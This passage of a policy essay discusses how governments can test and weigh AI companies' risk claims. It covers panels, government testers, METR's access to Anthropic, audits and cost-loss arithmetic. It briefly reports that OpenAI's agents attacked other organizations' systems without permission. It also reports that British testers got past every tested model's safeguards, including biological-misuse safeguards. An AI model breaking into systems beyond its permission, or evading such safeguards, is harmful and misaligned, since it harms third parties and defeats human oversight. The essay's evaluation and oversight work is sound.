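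There is also evidence that Amodei is sincere. He was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had Anthropic to promote. Evaluators with employee-like access could find things that embarrass the company, so admitting them carries some risk. AI stocks also fell after the chief executives called for a slowdown, which is evidence against the call being an advertisement.

Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own stock sale until it could "make confident safety decisions." But the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe, because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

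Vance's suspicion is easier to check, because officials can read a proposal to see who would have to comply. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is the opposite of what a rule designed to crush small rivals would do. A proposal that required every developer to buy the same expensive audits would deserve more suspicion.

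Internal documents would be better evidence than anything the companies publish, because a warning not meant for publication cannot be an advertisement. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that managers at OpenAI had dismissed safety concerns raised by their own staff, months before the company's agents attacked other organizations' systems. If that is right, some staff were worried when it brought them no publicity, and their managers did not act as though they shared the concern. Lobbying records would also help, since Wei and colleagues found that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. A company's willingness to accept fines, or a limit that bound it before its rivals, would be useful evidence as well.

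Investigators can also check some of the claims directly. OpenAI's agents attacked systems they had no permission to access, and Amodei's motive for writing about it doesn't change that.

### The case for not slowing down

The administration's main argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will catch up. The people asking for a slowdown accept much of this. The employees wrote that no country wants to slow alone, and Amodei supports controls on exporting advanced technology to China. But those asking for a slowdown disagree with Trump about whether China would join an agreement and whether anyone could verify its compliance. Xi's remark in Shenzhen is a reason to explore an agreement, but it is weak evidence that China would join one, because it committed China to nothing.

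Slowing down could also delay life-saving uses of AI. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. That is a tiny part of the 25 percent risk estimated by the safety leaders, but about a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The delay could instead increase the risk if it let a less careful country take the lead, and AI researchers have no special skill at predicting whether that would happen.

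The administration's distrust of the companies is also reasonable, but it should apply to both sides of the argument. In 2024, Wei's interviewees reported that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. Trump now makes a similar argument. It may still be true, but the companies' past use of it is a reason to seek advice on China from people who don't own shares in AI companies.

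In early October Vance compared the alarm over AI and the attempts to regulate it with governments' response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). The comparison has some merit. Fear can lead governments to adopt measures before weighing the harm they do, and Sweden managed without a mandatory lockdown. But British ministers acted too late, partly because they underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. Amodei makes a similar argument about AI that speeds up its own development. Deciding which lesson applies requires knowing how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

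### Override, or a choice between experts?

When Trump refused to slow AI down, experts were divided, with no mature consensus like the one on HIV. Their estimates of the danger differ enormously. In a survey reported in November, more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but a large minority did not. The decision also depended on China's likely response and on how much risk to accept to stay ahead. Computer scientists alone couldn't settle those questions, and the decision involved a value judgment that belonged to an elected leader.

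Trump's claim that the warnings were about things that won't happen is different because it is factual, and few experts would make it so confidently. Even the superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates in the 2022 tournament, did not put the risk at zero. Trump offered no probability and cited no evidence that the experts had overlooked.

The employees' July request to develop the means to slow AI is also harder to refuse than a slowdown itself. Developing those means would cost far less than slowing down, so under the cost-loss rule even a fairly small chance of needing them would justify the work. The White House has since agreed to a channel with China for incidents and obtained the companies' promise of outside evaluators. Neither measure would let the government slow the companies down if it later decided it had to.

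## How governments can get AI advice they can check

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a government that doubts their word needs advice from someone else. Scientific panels can review the published research and are fairly independent of the companies, but they see little that isn't public. Outside testers can see more by examining the models, but usually on terms the companies set.

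### Scientific panels

The best-established panel writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. The British government pays for the panel's staff. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, which came out in early 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

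The authors summarize evidence and do not recommend policies. They may cite studies that have not been peer reviewed, which keeps the report current but makes readers depend more on the authors' judgment. Where experts disagree, as they do about whether people could lose control of AI, the authors describe the range of views. They found broad agreement that officials should judge openly released models by how much danger they add beyond what people can already do with other tools. A yearly report soon goes out of date, so the authors also published two shorter updates in late 2025.

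A newer United Nations panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report in 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's work, but that the panel did not disclose the amounts or conditions. It did not publish its members' financial interests either. The panel wrote that "no member endorses every point," but a minister reading the report cannot tell who disagreed about what. The panel also warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on developers' figures for what AI can do.

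The critics do not claim that anyone has captured the panel, and it may be too early to expect every procedure to be in place for a preliminary report. But disclosing members' interests takes little effort and lets other people check for conflicts. When Kennedy accused the US vaccine advisers of conflicts of interest, researchers could test the charge because members had been declaring their interests for years. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee to decide when members must stay out of a discussion, and pooled funding so that no government pays for a particular finding.

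Bommasani thinks somebody should also work out what AI researchers agree on. He proposes doing this through NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He would base the process on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. They also define their terms by probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent. Such a scale would have made it harder for Sencer to overstate the odds of a swine flu pandemic.

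Bommasani would start with a year-round working group, a special category for papers, and a public debate with surveys of researchers before and after. The conference depends heavily on AI industry money, and many attendees work for AI companies, but Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. He would keep to technical questions, such as which tests of a model are reliable, and sensibly leave out whether governments should regulate AI now.

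Seeking consensus can also hide the worst possibilities, as Bommasani acknowledges. In 2007 the IPCC could not agree on how fast polar ice might flow into the sea, so it left any acceleration of that flow out of its main projections of sea-level rise. AI researchers disagree most about extreme risks, so a minister should ask a panel for the range of its members' estimates as well as its shared conclusion.

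The European Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel in 2026 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. Its members, unlike those of the other advisory bodies, can send the regulator a formal alert about a particular model.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a publicly funded part of a government department. Companies let it test many of their models before release, but they do so voluntarily. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had tried, a finding companies would have had little reason to publish themselves. It also reported progress. Getting past the safeguards against one kind of biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

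The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing and giving the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes an analyst who warned that early access may come too late. Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government learned of it. Another analyst objected that officials were classifying the details of how the system would work, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge the testing.

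Officials also need to know what a test result means. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's reasoning.

### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators at METR have had closer access to an AI company than most outsiders. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

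Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's main analysis of test scores, the speedup was 1.9-fold, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation.

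Stanford's questions help to check the claim that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast. The estimate behind it covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier work might be slower, so the claim is broader than the evidence supports. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but that is different from the pace of AI development, and people are poor judges of their own speedup.

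Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the cuts mattered, so Anthropic had less control than Ethyl did over the Bureau of Mines' research on leaded petrol. But readers had to trust METR on a great deal they couldn't check. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version, Anthropic refused, though White (2026) accepted in the company's reply of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

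Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence has some merit, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the problem worse. A government could still check the evidence by using people with security clearances, as Congress's encryption committee did. Staff of the AI Security Institute could read it in confidence and tell Parliament only whether it supports METR's estimate.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Yet METR cannot repeat its study unless Anthropic gives it access again, which could discourage harsh findings. Its record so far is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion,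 partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, it said that Anthropic's August report had understated how much progress was speeding up.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Each outside evaluator also gives thieves another target, as each extra key holder does in encryption. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

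### Auditors required by law

Anthropic invited METR in and could stop inviting it. Two American bills would require outside audits of the largest developers, but Congress has passed neither. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Under an Illinois bill, auditors would judge only whether the company was following its own plan. That limit has the same weakness as letting banks use their own risk models to set how much capital they must hold.

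Transformer read the June draft as letting companies ignore the auditors' recommendations, though a congressional aide said the final bill would make them binding. The draft would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, and several safety groups opposed it. In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the audits and sets duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

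The June draft would require developers to hire their auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. CAISI could assign AI auditors in the same way and pay them with a fee collected from the companies.

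### Getting more out of divided experts

Auditors can find out what a model does today, but ministers also need forecasts, on which experts disagree. They could ask each adviser for written probabilities on questions that will have answers within a year. Suppose one adviser gives an 80 percent chance to each of 20 events and another gives 60 percent. If 16 happen, that result is about six times as likely under the first adviser's forecasts as under the second's, or less if the events are related. These scores would show who understands the pace of AI progress, but not whose estimate of catastrophe to trust, since the 2022 tournament found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on such questions and their estimates of catastrophe.

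Experts who disagree can also design a study together and write down beforehand what each result would mean. The worried experts and skeptics who spent weeks discussing extinction from AI in 2024 barely changed their views, so a narrower question would be better. For example, company researchers and skeptical academics could randomly assign research tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did with programmers, and compare how long the tasks take.

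Experts who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if a warning sign appears. Anthropic has set a warning threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. In the public version of its August report, the company said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2," though according to Brinsa the private version described a higher true figure as plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models.

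When reasonable methods give results anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, whoever picks the method also decides whether the company has crossed a threshold of 2. An agreed threshold should therefore specify the method, who applies it and what happens when it is crossed.

Lay panels are better suited to questions about values. In 2024 Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends, but their task was broad and no decision depended on their answer. The Cambridge review board, by contrast, had a specific laboratory to approve or reject. A panel on AI could do similar work if a government asked it a specific question, such as how much delay in new medicines people would accept to halve a given risk.

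### Whether to wait for firmer evidence

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Transformer noted that many of those calling for it doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. The AI community decides which risks to study, so a lack of evidence may only mean that few people have looked. Opponents of rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s made similar demands for proof, as Kehoe did for lead in 1925. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should aim first to help people find and study the risks.

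AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes and rejects the opposing view that precautions are often premature and would delay AI's benefits. Acting on speculation does have drawbacks, as the swine flu vaccinations and NIH's frozen guidelines showed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic shut off two of its models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues cite this as the kind of reckless intervention that governments make when they lack settled rules.

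The two sides are right about different measures. Requiring companies to report incidents or let auditors in costs little, is easy to repeal and produces the evidence that skeptics ask for. Shutting off a model or stopping its development costs much more, so governments need better evidence before doing it.

### Two estimates of the same catastrophe

The cost-loss rule can show when a disagreement between experts matters. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 0.4 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. Suppose also that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The expected loss is $40 billion on the first estimate and $300 billion on the second, and a precaution is worth at most the share of that loss it would prevent.

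| Share of such catastrophes the precaution would prevent | Most it is worth at 0.4% | Most it is worth at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One in 40 | $1 billion | $7.5 billion |
| One in four | $10 billion | $75 billion |
| Half | $20 billion | $150 billion |

CAISI's proposed budget would come to $1 billion over the ten years. Even the less worried group should support it if they think the agency's work would prevent one in 40 such catastrophes. Officials can therefore fund it without first deciding which experts are right.

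Officials still have to decide whether to take a precaution that costs $30 billion and would prevent one catastrophe in four. It is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1.2 percent, which is between the two groups' estimates. The average of the two estimates is 1.7 percent, so officials who trust both groups equally should go ahead. The precaution is not worth its cost if they give the more worried group less than about 31 percent of the weight.

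Better evidence is also worth paying for. Suppose officials think each group is equally likely to be right. At 1.7 percent, the $30 billion precaution is worth $42.5 billion, so buying it now would gain $12.5 billion on average. If a study could first tell them which group was right, they would buy the precaution only if it was the worried group. They would then gain $45 billion half the time, or $22.5 billion on average, so the study would be worth up to $10 billion. No study of AI can settle the question that reliably, but one with a 1 in 20 chance of settling it would still be worth about $500 million.

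Neither estimate would justify a slowdown that cost $500 billion, even one that removed the danger completely. Most people who want a slowdown fear a much larger loss, such as human extinction, and putting a price on that is a value judgment.
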